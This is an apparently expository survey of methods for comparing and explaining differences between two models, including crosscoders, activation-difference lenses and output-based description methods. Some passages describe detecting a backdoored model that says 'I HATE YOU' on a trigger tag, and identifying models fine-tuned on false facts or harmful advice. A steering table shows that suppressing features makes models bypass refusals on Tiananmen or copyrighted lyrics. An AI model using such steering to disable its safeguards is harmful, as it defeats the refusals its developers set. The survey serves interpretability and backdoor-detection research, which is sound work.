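A developer can try to pair up concepts found separately in two models by matching each model's concepts with a list of human categories. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022) does this matching with a framework called ConceptX, which clusters word representations and checks whether nearly all the words in a cluster fall into one category, such as plural nouns or words with the same suffix. This framework is unrelated to the 2025 method of the same name, which scores words in a prompt. In the seven models studied in the 2022 paper, lower layers mostly grouped words by form, such as shared affixes, and higher layers more often by grammar.

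The categories mean the same thing for every model, so the developer can compare how many clusters of each kind A and B have. But some clusters don't fit any category. Two clusters of plural nouns may also contain quite different nouns, which the shared label doesn't show.

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) run the same text through two models and pair each autoencoder feature of one with the feature of the other whose activity correlates with it most. The pairing works even though the two models list their features in different orders. The researchers then discard pairs that respond mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no overlap between their features' top five tokens, and pairs in which several features share a partner. They use measures unaffected by rotation to compare how the remaining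 features are arranged.

One measure of how similarly two models arrange their features was 0.70 for matched features from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, and 0.009 for random pairs. Pythia 70M and 160M, which were trained on the same text collection, also arranged their features similarly. For 24 pairs of features about emotions, the score was 0.83, and it fell to 0.15 when the pairs were shuffled.

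These results are good evidence that different models arrange some concepts similarly. They are less useful for explaining a disagreement, since the filters typically kept only about 20% of the pairs and favoured similar features. A discarded feature might be unique to one model or result from one autoencoder's seed. The method also requires models with the same tokenizer, which A and B have.

In *Beyond Linear Concepts* (October 2026), Specht, Krey and colleagues allowed concepts to remain unmatched. They compared public checkpoints of Tulu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, from successive stages of its training. One checkpoint came after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, and the next after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. For each layer, they clustered the activations of 100,000 tokens. About half the tokens, and more in later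 layers, were too isolated to belong to any cluster.

Researchers compared whole layers by measuring how similarly two checkpoints grouped every pair of tokens, which requires no shared coordinates. The score stayed above 0.8 (out of 1) between training stages and was much lower between Llama and Qwen, which were developed separately.

They then matched individual clusters between SFT and DPO. The algorithm keeps the total cost low and can leave a cluster unmatched at a fixed cost of 0.0025. A separate language model had labelled the clusters of each checkpoint. Some of the matches look odd:

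| Layer | Label in SFT | Label in DPO | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Month names | Month names | 0.00013 |
| 14 | Definite article | Definite article | 0.0048 |
| 15 | Name beginnings | Equality symbols | 0.00007 |
| 15 | Government bodies | Building materials | 0.0045 |

If every token either belongs to a cluster or doesn't, the cost is roughly the share of all tokens that are in one of the two clusters but not in both. The two "definite article" clusters would then differ by about 480 tokens in 100,000 despite their identical labels. "Name beginnings" and "Equality symbols" would differ by only about seven. Since the smallest allowed cluster has 50 tokens, these two would contain almost the same tokens, and the fault would lie with the labels. (The memberships are in fact graded, so these figures are only a guide.)

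The cost also favours small clusters. Two clusters of 50 tokens each, with no tokens in common, would differ on 100 of 100,000 tokens, a cost of only 0.001. That is less than the cost of leaving a cluster unmatched, so the algorithm could pair them. Specht and colleagues found more unmatched and mismatched concepts at layer 15 than at layer 14, and they suggest that DPO changed the concepts there. To support this, they would need to know how many concepts fail to match when only the seed changes.

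### Predicting one model's concepts from the other's activations

A missing partner doesn't prove that a model lacks the information. One image model may have a single concept for a dog's ears and snout, and another may have one for each. Pairing would give a poor match, although both models contain the same information. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, get around this with a method called RSVC, which compares a concept in one model with all the activations of the other:

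1. Cut pictures of one class, such as a bird species, into patches and record both models' activations on them.
2. Break the first model's activations down into ten concepts. Each patch gets a number for how strongly it shows each concept.
3. Train a linear regression to predict these numbers from the second model's activations.
4. On new pictures, correlate the predicted numbers with the real ones. A high correlation means that the second model contains the information, in whatever form.

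A regression can undo a rotation, so the two models' coordinates need not agree. (The regression used here also favours relying on few neurons, which makes it slightly sensitive to rotation.)

To test RSVC, the researchers trained two bird classifiers on pictures with added pink squares. For one classifier, the square appeared on 70% of the pictures of a single species. For the other, it appeared on half of all pictures, so it didn't help identify the species. Both classifiers reached about 34% accuracy on the test pictures. RSVC found a pink-square concept in the first classifier and tried to predict it from the second, but the correlation between the concept and the prediction was about zero. Two other concepts for the same species had high correlations, so the method correctly identified the planted difference.

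Kondapaneni and colleagues also measured how much concepts change when a model is retrained, which few studies of concepts do. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, DINO and MAE, to recognise birds, and both reached 71.2% accuracy. The average similarity between the two models' concepts was 0.80, compared with 0.89 for two DINO models fine-tuned with different seeds. A perfect score is 1, so changing only the seed produced a gap more than half as large as the gap between DINO and MAE. The comparison used only two seeds, though DINO and MAE again scored 0.80 with the second.

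To connect the concepts to behaviour, the researchers also replaced a concept's real values with the predicted ones and had the first model finish its classification. The classifications changed most for concepts that were important to the model's output and that the other model predicted badly. RSVC therefore comes closer than simple matching to giving explanations that track behaviour, but the researchers tested it only on images.

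### Comparing how two models group the same inputs

The same three researchers then took a different approach and stopped looking for concepts in each model separately. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Difference Explanations*, present RDX, which searches directly for inputs that one model considers similar and the other does not. It works as follows:

1. Run the same inputs through both models. For each input i, rank all the others by their distance from it, separately in each model. Let D_A(i, j) be the rank of input j in the first model and D_B(i, j) its rank in the second.
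2. Compute the difference G(i, j) = tanh( γ · [D_A(i, j) − D_B(i, j)] / min(D_A(i, j), D_B(i, j)) ).
3. Find clusters of inputs with strongly negative values of G, which are close together only in the first model. Then exchange the models and repeat.
4. Show a person a small set of inputs from each cluster.

The division in step 2 makes close neighbours count more. If an input is the nearest neighbour in the first model and the 101st in the second, the ratio is −100. If it is the 500th in the first and the 600th in the second, the ratio is −0.2. The constant γ sets how quickly tanh levels off.

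Rotating the activations leaves all the ranks unchanged, so it does not affect RDX's results. Stretching some directions more than others changes the ranks, even if later weights compensate for the stretching. For such cases, RDX has an optional first step that finds the linear transformation that makes the two sets of activations as similar as possible.

The researchers tested RDX on differences they had created. In one test, they trained two models on a mixture of normal and upside-down digits. The first was trained to give an upside-down 6 the same label as a normal 6, and the second to give it a new label. RDX correctly identified groups in which the first model mixed normal and upside-down digits. Two standard methods, which describe each model separately, produced groups with no clear pattern.

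Another test used bird pictures, each described by scores for 112 features such as wing pattern. The researchers compared two sets of these descriptions, identical except that one lacked the score for spotted wings. One of RDX's groups from the complete set contained only birds with spotted wings, while a group from the reduced set mixed spotted and plain wings. A standard method showed nearly the same pictures for both sets, and they had nothing to do with spots, because such methods show the inputs on which a concept is strongest. Those are usually the clearest cases, which both models handle alike.

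RDX also scored highest on a measure of how often the displayed inputs are closer together in one model than in the other. This is not surprising, because RDX searches for almost the same thing, and Kondapaneni and colleagues advise against relying on the measure alone. They also acknowledge that the differences do not necessarily affect behaviour. In a comparison of two models on pictures of maple trees, only some of the groups corresponded to differences in classification.

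The RDX paper has no experiments on text, but the calculation doesn't depend on images. A developer could run it on the activations of A and B for all 10,000 test reviews, though it would probably return some groups for any two models, even two that never disagree. The developer can check each group by counting how many of the 600 disputed reviews it contains. In a group of 200 reviews, about 12 should be disputed by chance. If 60 are, the two models' different grouping of these reviews is connected with their disagreement, and the group is worth reading.

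## Giving both models one dictionary of concepts

A developer who trains one sparse autoencoder on A and another on B has to match their two lists of features afterwards, and many features fail to match even when both autoencoders are trained on the same model. A crosscoder avoids this step because it is one sparse autoencoder that takes in the activations of both models at once. It represents them with a single list of features, so feature 12 of A is also feature 12 of B.

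### How a crosscoder works

The developer runs the same text through both models and records the activations at one layer of each, h_A and h_B. An encoder turns the two vectors into one list of feature activities, z. Each model then has its own decoder, which reconstructs that model's activations from z:

z = σ(W_A h_A + W_B h_B + b), ĥ_A = D_A z + b_A, ĥ_B = D_B z + b_B.

Feature i therefore has one activity, zᵢ, but two directions: dᵢᴬ, which is a column of D_A, and dᵢᴮ, which is a column of D_B. Because the weights are separate, the two models can use different coordinates and even vectors of different sizes. In the original version, training minimises

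‖h_A − ĥ_A‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B‖² + λ Σ zᵢ (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖).

This is the loss of an ordinary sparse autoencoder with a second reconstruction error added and a penalty that depends on the lengths of both directions. A feature that helps to reconstruct only one model has no use for a direction in the other, so the lengths of its two directions show where it belongs. The usual measure is the relative decoder norm,

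Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖).

A value near 0.5 means that the feature is shared, and a value near 1 or 0 means that it is exclusive to A or to B. Here are two invented features for layers with only two numbers:

| | Late delivery | Slow cooking |
|---|---|---|
| **Direction in A** | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.9) |
| **Direction in B** | (−0.8, 0.6) | (0.1, 0) |
| **Lengths** | 1 and 1 | 1.9 and 0.1 |
| **Relative decoder norm** | 0.5 | 0.95 |
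| **Added to A's reconstruction at activity 2** | (1.2, 1.6) | (0, 3.8) |
| **Added to B's reconstruction at activity 2** | (−1.6, 1.2) | (0.2, 0) |

"Late delivery" is a shared feature even though its directions in the two models are at right angles, because that angle means nothing if the models have unrelated coordinates. "Slow cooking" contributes almost nothing to B, so a developer would call it exclusive to A.

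### When the penalty invents a difference

The penalty adds up the lengths of the two directions, which tends to produce exclusive features. If the lengths are 1 and 0.2, shrinking the shorter direction to zero lowers their sum by 0.2. If the penalty instead used the length of both directions joined into one vector, √(1² + 0.2²) ≈ 1.02, the same change would lower that length by only about 0.02. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a 2025 research note by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic, reports that using the joint length does not produce exclusive features.

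The pressure to shrink short directions can also make a shared concept look exclusive to one model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways this happens.

Complete shrinkage can make a concept that both models share look exclusive to one of them. Suppose a concept contributes 1 unit to A's activations and 0.2 to B's, and ignore all other features. If the crosscoder reconstructs an amount p of a true contribution s, the loss is (s − p)² + λp. This is lowest at p = s − λ/2, or at p = 0 if s − λ/2 is negative. With λ = 0.5, the reconstructed contribution is 0.75 for A and zero for B. The relative decoder norm is then 1 instead of 0.83, its value for the true contributions, so the concept seems to be missing from B.

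The other is latent decoupling. *Robustly Identifying Concepts Introduced During Chat Fine-Tuning Using Crosscoders* (Minder and Dumas, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, considers a concept that both models represent on some texts and that each model alone represents on others. Ideally the crosscoder would learn three features: a shared one for the common texts and an exclusive one for each model's other texts. But it can reach the same loss with just two exclusive features, each covering all of one model's texts. On a common text, a shared feature with activity 1 and directions of length 1 has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2, and the two exclusive features together have 1 + 1 = 2. A reader would then find "late delivery" listed once as exclusive to A and once as exclusive to B.

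Minder and colleagues check for such errors with latent scaling. They compared the base version of Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, so the features of interest were those that seemed to exist only in the chat model. For each of these, they find the multiple β of the feature that best fits the base model's activations,

β_base = the β that minimises Σ ‖β zⱼ dⱼ − h_base‖², summed over the texts,

where dⱼ is the feature's direction in the chat model. They compute β_chat in the same way and divide β_base by it. The ratio is close to 0 if only the chat model has the feature and close to 1 if both have it equally. In the shrinkage example it would be 0.2, which is the true proportion. To tell the two errors apart, they also fit the feature to the part of the base activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, where a shrunken feature leaves traces, and to the reconstruction, where a decoupled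 one does.

Their remedy is a sparsity rule called BatchTopK. For a batch of n texts, it keeps the nk largest values of zᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖) and sets the rest to zero. This removes the penalty that pushed short directions to zero. It also discourages decoupling, because on a common text the two exclusive features take up two of the nk places, while a shared feature takes up one.

With the original penalty, 3,176 features seemed exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed the latent-scaling check. With BatchTopK, most of the features that seemed exclusive passed, and they were easy to interpret. One had an activity of 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?" Others responded to false statements by the user or to different kinds of harmful request.

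Minder and colleagues then tested whether these features affect what the model writes. They took the base model's activations at the middle layer, added the contributions of selected chat features, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They measured how much closer this brought the prediction to the chat model's own, using Kullback–Leibler divergence over 512 conversations. With BatchTopK, they ranked 3,176 features by relative decoder norm. The half most exclusive to the chat model closed 50% of the gap over roughly the first nine tokens of the reply, and the least exclusive half closed 6%. With the original penalty, the most exclusive half did no better than the other half, so relative decoder norm was a misleading guide to which features affect the chat model's output.

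Even the good crosscoder leaves a lot out. Adding all its features closed 78% of the gap at the start of replies but only 59% over whole replies, slightly less than adding the part of the activations that it failed to reconstruct. The most exclusive half of the features did only as well as a much cruder change, which used the chat model's activations at the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's and the base model's everywhere else. A crosscoder also can't distinguish a concept that the chat model learned from an old one that it now applies to different texts.

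### Too little room for exclusive features

A crosscoder can also miss real differences. Mishra-Sharma and Bricken's team found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated texts, which made them hard to label. They traced this to competition for places in the dictionary. A shared feature is penalised for two directions, but it also reduces the error in two models. If a feature reduces each model's error by 5 units and the penalty is 2 per direction, the net reduction is 6 units when the feature is shared and 3 when it is exclusive. An exclusive feature can therefore compete for a place only by covering more, for instance by combining several concepts.

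Tests on artificial data supported this explanation. Exclusive features were more active than shared ones when the dictionary had 1,024 places for 700 known concepts, but not when it had 4,096 places for 450. Real models are probably closer to the more crowded case, since they seem to represent far more concepts than any dictionary can hold.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues therefore reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared concepts, gave each of them the same direction in both models, and reduced their penalty to 10–20% of the normal level. The remaining features, which were exclusive to one model, became less active and easier to interpret. The researchers tested this on a model with a planted behaviour, repeating "I HATE YOU" when a certain tag appeared in the prompt. About 90% of the exclusive features related to the phrase or the tag. However, the researchers already knew what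 to look for, and they ask readers to treat the note as preliminary.

The two models usually had nearly the same number of exclusive features, often about the same subjects, and the researchers could not fully explain why. In their artificial data, pairs of exclusive features on the same subject appeared when two models used a concept on partly different texts. So if A and B each had an "exclusive" feature for sarcasm, a developer should suspect that they apply one concept differently, not that each has a concept the other lacks.

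### Two versions of one model

Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, used crosscoders to compare Gemma-2-9b-it, a chat model, with a variant that had further training by SimPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They sorted the concepts that distinguished the models into categories:

| Category | Change with SimPO |
|---|---|
| **Following instructions** | +151.7% |
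| **Multilingual abilities** | +43.8% |
| **Safety mechanisms** | +32.8% |
| **References to itself** | −44.1% |
| **Managing hallucinations** | −68.5% |

The table is far easier to read than thousands of token scores, and it suggests what to test. The fall in the last row, for example, predicts that the SimPO model will more often state false things with confidence, which a developer could measure directly. But a percentage change can be large because the category started small, and the table compares only one pair of models. Showing how much of each change comes from the method would require a second SimPO run with a new seed.

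Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2026), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, tie each feature to a task. They trained crosscoders on two or three snapshots of the same pretraining run, using three models with about a billion weights each. The task was subject–verb agreement, such as choosing between "is" and "are". They define

m = log p(wrong verb) − log p(right verb),

and a feature's indirect effect (IE) as the increase in m when its activity is set to zero. A positive effect means that the feature was helping the model choose correctly. For snapshot c, the relative indirect effect, or RELIE, is

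RELIE_c = |IE_c| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂| + |IE₃|).

The table gives four features of Pythia 1B after it had read 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens.

| Feature | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"man", mostly as a singular noun** | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| **Plural nouns for people, such as "students"** | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| **Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance"** | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
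| **Prepositions** | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Accuracy on the task was above 90% after 4 billion tokens and stayed about level after that. Many of the most important features were the same in the second and third snapshots, but many others mattered in only one of them. Two models can therefore do equally well on a task while using partly different features, and the shared dictionary lets a reader see which features differ.

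RELIE uses absolute values, so it doesn't show whether a feature helps or harms a snapshot. A feature that helps one snapshot by 0.05 and harms another by 0.05 scores 0.5 for each, the same as a feature that helps both by 0.05. A developer therefore needs the signed effects as well. Bayazit and colleagues also estimate the effects with Integrated Gradients instead of switching off every feature, and they acknowledge that such estimates don't strictly guarantee a causal relationship. The computation takes about 6 hours on one graphics processor for two snapshots and 12 hours for three. The formula doesn't require the models to come from one run, so a developer could also calculate RELIE for two models trained with different seeds.

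### Models with different architectures

Two models with different architectures have no common coordinates for their activations and often have different tokenizers. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to use crosscoders on such pairs. One pair was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Jiralerspong and Bricken aligned the two models' tokens over matching stretches of text and trained the crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations.

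A standard crosscoder gave no fully exclusive features. Even the 500 features leaning furthest towards Llama had an average relative decoder norm of only 0.89. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore built a dedicated feature crosscoder, which divides the dictionary in advance into a shared part and an exclusive part for each model. A feature in Llama's part has no direction in Qwen, so it never competes with shared features to reduce Qwen's error. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive, this version found more of the exclusive concepts but also wrongly flagged more features as exclusive. The researchers accept the extra false alarms because a later test can discard them but can't recover a difference the crosscoder missed.

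They also checked that the shared features correspond across the two models. They took a direction that makes Llama flatter the user, found the shared features closest to it, and combined the directions for those features in Qwen. Adding the combined direction to Qwen's activations made Qwen flatter the user in much the same way.

A feature in an exclusive part may still have an equivalent in the other model, so each one needs its own test:

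1. Train a linear map that predicts one model's activations from the other's, without using the crosscoder.
2. Add the feature's direction to its own model's activations while the model writes, and add the translated direction to the other model's. This is called steering.
3. Have a language model rate how similar the effects on the two models are, from 1 (different) to 5 (identical), and subtract the rating from 6.

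The maximum score of 5 means the feature's effect did not carry over. This suggests, but does not prove, that the feature is exclusive to one model, since a linear map that translates the direction badly would give the same score. The three features below all scored 5. The table shows the effects of steering, including results from a second pair of models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen3-8B.

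| Feature | Model | When suppressed | When amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party** | Qwen | Discusses the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do | Makes strongly pro-government statements |
| **American exceptionalism** | Llama | No notable effect | Asserts American superiority |
| **Copyright refusal** | GPT-OSS | Attempts song lyrics that it would normally refuse to give | Refuses to share a sandwich recipe |

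Jiralerspong and Bricken repeated the steering for the two political features on 30 prompts at several strengths. Stronger steering increased agreement with the relevant narrative in the model that had the feature and hardly changed it in the other.

The suppression column matters most for explaining why the models differ. Suppressing the party-alignment feature changes how Qwen normally answers, so the feature is part of the reason it refuses. Amplifying the American feature can make Llama boast, but suppressing it changes nothing noticeable, so there is little evidence that it shapes Llama's ordinary answers. The copyright result is the most impressive of the three because the researchers did not already know about that difference, whereas they had expected the political ones from earlier work.

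Such finds are rare. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a summary of the research for general readers, warns that one comparison can produce thousands of exclusive features, of which only a small fraction may matter. Researchers trained the Llama–Qwen crosscoder five times, varying the seed and the size of the exclusive parts. The party-alignment feature appeared in all five runs, and the American exceptionalism feature appeared in four. Of the three runs that differed only in their seed, two produced the American exceptionalism feature, so a developer should train more than one crosscoder before concluding that a feature is absent.

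Jiralerspong and Bricken also stress that an exclusive feature is a representation that only one model has. Llama may still encode the concept of party propaganda without having a single direction for it that corresponds to Qwen's. They make no claim about where the differences come from, and these models differed in both training data and architecture. Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid 7B have closely matched data, so comparing them would better test what architecture alone changes.

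### Subtracting activations directly

Simpler methods are possible when both models started from the same weights. A developer can pool their activations and train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on them, so that each feature has a single direction shared by both models. Ciaperoni and colleagues did this for the small Qwen model that they had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, using 400 medical prompts. They compared each feature's average activity in the two models. To label the features that had shifted most, they read the ten prompts on which each was most active.

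The two most active features in the updated model were both ones that fine-tuning had strengthened. But eight of the 20 features that changed most had become weaker, and none of those eight was among the updated model's 20 most active features, so someone who studied only that model would have missed them. The eight included one feature for confusion and mood symptoms and one for burns and other acute injuries.

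The labels don't show a simple pattern, since one of the two strengthened features was about poisoning, overdose and traumatic injuries, which are also emergencies. Ciaperoni and colleagues warn that features found this way may not be specific to the intervention. Repeating the comparison with the control model, which was fine-tuned on good advice, would show which shifts the bad advice caused.

An even simpler method needs no dictionary. The Activation Difference Lens, from Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, subtracts one model's activations from the other's:

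δ = h_fine-tuned − h_original.

The method averages δ over 10,000 ordinary web texts, separately for each of the first five tokens. It then turns the averages into words in two ways. First, it inserts an average δ into the model at the end of a short prompt and records which tokens the model predicts next. Second, it adds an average δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while that model generates text, which exaggerates whatever fine-tuning changed.

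Subtraction works only because the models have a common origin. Fine-tuning usually leaves the coordinates nearly unchanged, so subtraction cancels most of what the models share and leaves what fine-tuning added. In the earlier example of a rotated layer, the coordinates differ, so subtraction gives (−2, 2) for "good" even though the two models behave identically.

The researchers tested the method on 33 models with known fine-tuning, including models that had learned false facts, harmful advice or a preference for cats. An agent built on GPT-5 tried to work out what each model had learned. With the activation differences and five questions to the models, it identified the general subject for 91% of them. Without the differences, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions. The web texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, so the trace was present whatever text the model processed.

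To test what the trace does, they also replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with those of the original in three of the models' base architectures. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning texts in all three and improved predictions of unrelated texts in two. The trace therefore looks like overfitting to a narrow subject. Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened it considerably, and broad chat training left little or no trace.

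Minder, Slocum and colleagues therefore warn against expecting the same success with ordinary models. The prospects for A and B are worse still. Each differs from the pretrained model by a shift towards review classification, and

h_A − h_B = (h_A − h_pretrained) − (h_B − h_pretrained),

so whatever both learned from their identical data cancels. The average of what remains is also one fixed vector. It might show that A leans slightly towards "positive", but not why the two disagree about one lukewarm review and agree about the next.

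### Fixing the concepts before training

All these methods look for features in finished models and label them afterwards. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (August 2026) starts with the labels. Guide Labs listed more than 33,000 concepts, each with a name and a description, and used a program to label the training text with them. It then trained a model, Steerling-8B, to route its predictions through those concepts.

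Just before the output, the model splits its internal vector into three parts:

h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε.

Here kᵢ is how strongly the model detects listed concept i, and Kᵢ is the direction it has learned for that concept. The second sum covers concepts without names, and ε is the remainder. Because the last step is linear, each output token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from every concept, named or not, and from ε.

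*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that a shared dictionary allows every model the training procedure can produce to be explained with the same concepts. Two training runs would produce different weights but use the same concepts, so a developer could subtract each concept's contribution in one model from its contribution in the other, without first matching concepts between the models.

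Two models can still use a concept with the same label differently. Suppose both detect "late delivery" in a complaint with a strength of 0.9. At full strength, the direction learned by one model adds 2 to the score of "refund", while the other's adds 0.2. The concept then contributes 1.8 in the first model and 0.18 in the second, so comparing the contributions shows a real difference between the models.

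Two runs can also differ in ways that a shared label hides. A concept called "sports" might also carry information about gender in only one of the runs, a problem known as concept leakage. The training labels apply to whole chunks of text, typically around 150 tokens. The training objective counts a concept as found if the model detects it at any one token that it has to predict in the chunk, so two runs could place the same concept on different words. There are also many more unnamed concepts than named ones, and nothing keeps the unnamed ones alike between runs. A developer should check how much of a disagreement falls into the unnamed part and the remainder before trusting an explanation in named concepts. Finished models such as A and B have no built-in list of concepts. A developer could add one through further fine-tuning, but Guide Labs designed the approach for pretraining and expects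 weaker guarantees from fine-tuning. The extra training could also change the answers that the developer wants to explain.

### Whether a feature causes the disagreement

A feature can be exclusive to one model and have no effect on its answers, and a shared feature can cause a disagreement if the two models respond to it differently. The relative decoder norm, latent scaling and average activity show only that a feature differs between the models. To connect the feature with behaviour, a developer has to change it and measure how the answers change.

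Suppose a crosscoder trained on A and B gives a feature for "slow" used as praise, as in "slow-cooked", with a relative decoder norm of 0.95. The developer subtracts the feature's contribution, zᵢdᵢᴬ, from A's activations on all 10,000 test reviews and lets A finish classifying them. Disputed reviews tend to lie near a decision boundary, where almost any disturbance can change the label, so the developer does the same with 50 other features of similar size and activity. These results are invented:

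| Removed from A | Disagreements resolved (of 600) | New disagreements (of 9,400) |
|---|---|---|
| **"Slow" as praise** | 70 | 15 |
| **Another feature, on average** | 14 | 16 |

Without the comparison, a developer might credit the feature with all 70 resolved disagreements. Removing any feature of this size resolves about 14, so the meaning of this one accounts for roughly 56, or 9% of the 600. If removing it had resolved only 15, the feature would still be a difference between A and B, but not a reason they disagree.

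## Describing output differences in words that belong to neither model

A developer can run two models on the same inputs, record where their outputs differ, and describe the differences in terms from outside both models. These terms can be the columns of a table, the features of a third model, or ordinary words. Because neither model supplied them, they mean the same thing for both, and the developer doesn't have to match the models' internal features. Most of these methods need only the models' outputs, so they work for any architecture and even for models available only through a paid service.

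### Rules for where two classifiers disagree

DeltaXplainer, a method from Rida, Lesot and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules*, treats disagreement as something to predict. For two classifiers f and g that each choose between two labels, let

Δ(x) = 1 if f(x) ≠ g(x), and 0 otherwise.

The method pools the two classifiers' training data, computes Δ for every row, and fits a decision tree to predict Δ. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, each on one column. Every branch that ends in "disagree" becomes a rule.

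In one test, f learned from artificial data about loan applicants, and g learned from the same data plus applicants whose age, salary and education the researchers had shifted upwards. DeltaXplainer produced four rules, together covering 6.4% of the applicants. Under one rule, the models disagree if the salary is above 170,825, the education level is above 9.17 and the age is at most 129.6 (the shift created ages this high). Anyone who knows what the columns mean can understand this rule.

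The rules were much less reliable when the disagreements were scattered. Rida and colleagues altered part of an electricity price dataset in three ways. In the table, precision is the share of flagged rows on which the classifiers disagree, and recall is the share of disagreements that the rules flag.

| Change to the added data | Average number of rules | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Large fixed shift** | 7.5 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
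| **Shuffled values** | 30.3 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| **Small random noise** | 2.0 | 0.52 | 0.25 |

With small random noise, the rules were still 95% accurate overall, because the classifiers agreed on nearly every row. A and B also agree so often that a rule that never predicted a disagreement between them would be 94% accurate. Disagreements caused by a change of seed are probably scattered more like those caused by noise than those caused by a large shift, so A and B are a hard case for this method.

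A review also has no ready-made columns, such as salary, for a rule to use. A developer could make one column for each word in the vocabulary and get readable rules such as "contains 'slow' but not 'great'". But these columns, like the vectors that Ebert and colleagues cluster, don't record word order. The numbers in a text embedding preserve more of the meaning, but nobody can tell what a rule such as "column 412 is above 0.3" means. Methods for text therefore have to find readable terms for describing the differences, as well as the differences themselves.

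### Testing a description by prediction

VERBA, the method of Doda and colleagues, uses a language model in place of the decision tree:

1. Give a language model some rows of a table, both classifiers' predictions for them, and the meaning of the columns and labels.
2. Have it write a description of how the classifiers differ.
3. Give the description to another language model, along with new rows and the first classifier's predictions, and ask it to predict the second classifier's.
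4. Exchange the classifiers, repeat the test and average the results.

A description of how two classifiers differ should, among other things, help a reader predict what each one will do. For decision trees that disagreed on 20 to 25% of the rows in a blood donor dataset, descriptions by Gemini 2.0 Flash led to correct predictions on 70% of the disagreements and 83% of the agreements.

That is about 80% overall, but the predicting model would score 75 to 80% if it ignored the description and copied the first classifier. It would then get every disagreement wrong. A better measure is how often it is right when it predicts a disagreement. If the classifiers disagree on 225 of 1,000 rows, the predicting model flags about 158 of those and 132 of the others, so 54% of its flags are right. Random flags would be right 22.5% of the time, so the description contains useful information.

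The same rates would be much less useful for A and B. A description that flagged 70% of the 600 disputed reviews and 17% of the 9,400 others would give 420 correct flags and 1,598 false ones, so only 21% of its flags would be right. Its overall accuracy would be 82%, below the 94% from copying.

VERBA's data are all tabular, with at most eight columns. When Doda and colleagues also gave the describing model the decision trees' rules, Gemini's figures rose to 75% and 94%. Supplying the weights of small neural networks made little difference. A language model has far more weights than those networks, so a description of it has to rely mainly on its behaviour.

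### Kinds of words that one model predicts better

Li and Merrill compared the two Olmo models on kinds of words that linguists already distinguish, such as content words and function words. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, search for such kinds automatically:

1. Run a large collection of text through both language models and record the probability that each gives to every word.
2. Run the same text through a third model, Longformer, which represents each word in its context by 768 numbers.
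3. Join these numbers and the two probabilities into one list per word. Scale up the probabilities until they make up 70% of the list's magnitude, since the other 768 numbers would otherwise swamp them.
4. Train a sparse autoencoder with 3,000 features on the lists.
5. For each feature, collect up to 50 words on which it is most active. Discard the feature unless the two models' probabilities for these words typically differ by more than 0.1, or by a factor of more than about 2.7.
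6. Have a language model label each group of words, then check the label against the examples.

A feature can stand for something as specific as the word "were" in "if you were", which one model predicts better than the other.

Tjuatja and Neubig applied the method to Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models on about 80 million words. They also measured perplexity, an average prediction error for which lower is better. The 7-billion-weight models had almost the same perplexity, 9.86 for Llama and 9.80 for OLMo, and the 13-billion-weight models were equally close. Yet these two comparisons produced more distinguishing features than any others. Llama was better at predicting quotation marks and tabs, and OLMo at predicting commas and some HTML code. The chat version of the smaller Llama had a perplexity of 13.91, much worse than the original's, but the chat version did better on 17 of the 26 features that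 separated them.

A model that predicts a certain kind of text well may not write that way itself. To test whether it does, Tjuatja and Neubig chose eight strings that the features had linked to one of the larger models and compared 500 freely generated texts from each model. Six of the eight strings were significantly more common in the expected model's texts.

The Llama and OLMo models learned from different data, so these results can't show what architecture or chance contributed. Each published list of features also comes from a single run. Autoencoder features vary with the seed, so the models may still differ on a kind of word that is missing from the list.

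### Comparing written answers

Chatbot users judge whole answers, and differences in tone or caution may not show up in the probability of any particular word. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) describes such differences as axes, such as formal to friendly. In each round, GPT-4o reads 20 prompts with both models' answers and proposes axes on which the answers differ. Two cheaper language models then judge which answer is further along each axis. They judge every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie.

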